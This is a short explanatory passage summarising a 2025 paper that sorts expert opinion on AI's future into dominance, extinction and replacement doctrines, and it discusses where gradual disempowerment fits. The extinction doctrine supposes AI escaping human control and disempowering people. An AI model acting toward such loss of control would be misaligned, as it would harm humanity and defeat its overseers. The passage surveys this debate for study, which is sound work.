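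In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert opinion by how powerful experts expect AI to become and whether they think people can control it. Supporters of the "dominance doctrine" expect superintelligence soon and think its owners will control it, so they worry most about which country builds it first. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" also expect it soon but think people will lose control, which could lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over many jobs without ending civilisation or giving anyone overwhelming military power.

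Many experts hold a mixture of these views, and gradual disempowerment is particularly hard to classify. Amadori and colleagues include it in the extinction doctrine, but it begins much like the future described in the replacement doctrine, with AI doing most of the work while people live off what they own. The two doctrines differ on whether owners could keep their property and influence once nobody needed their labour.
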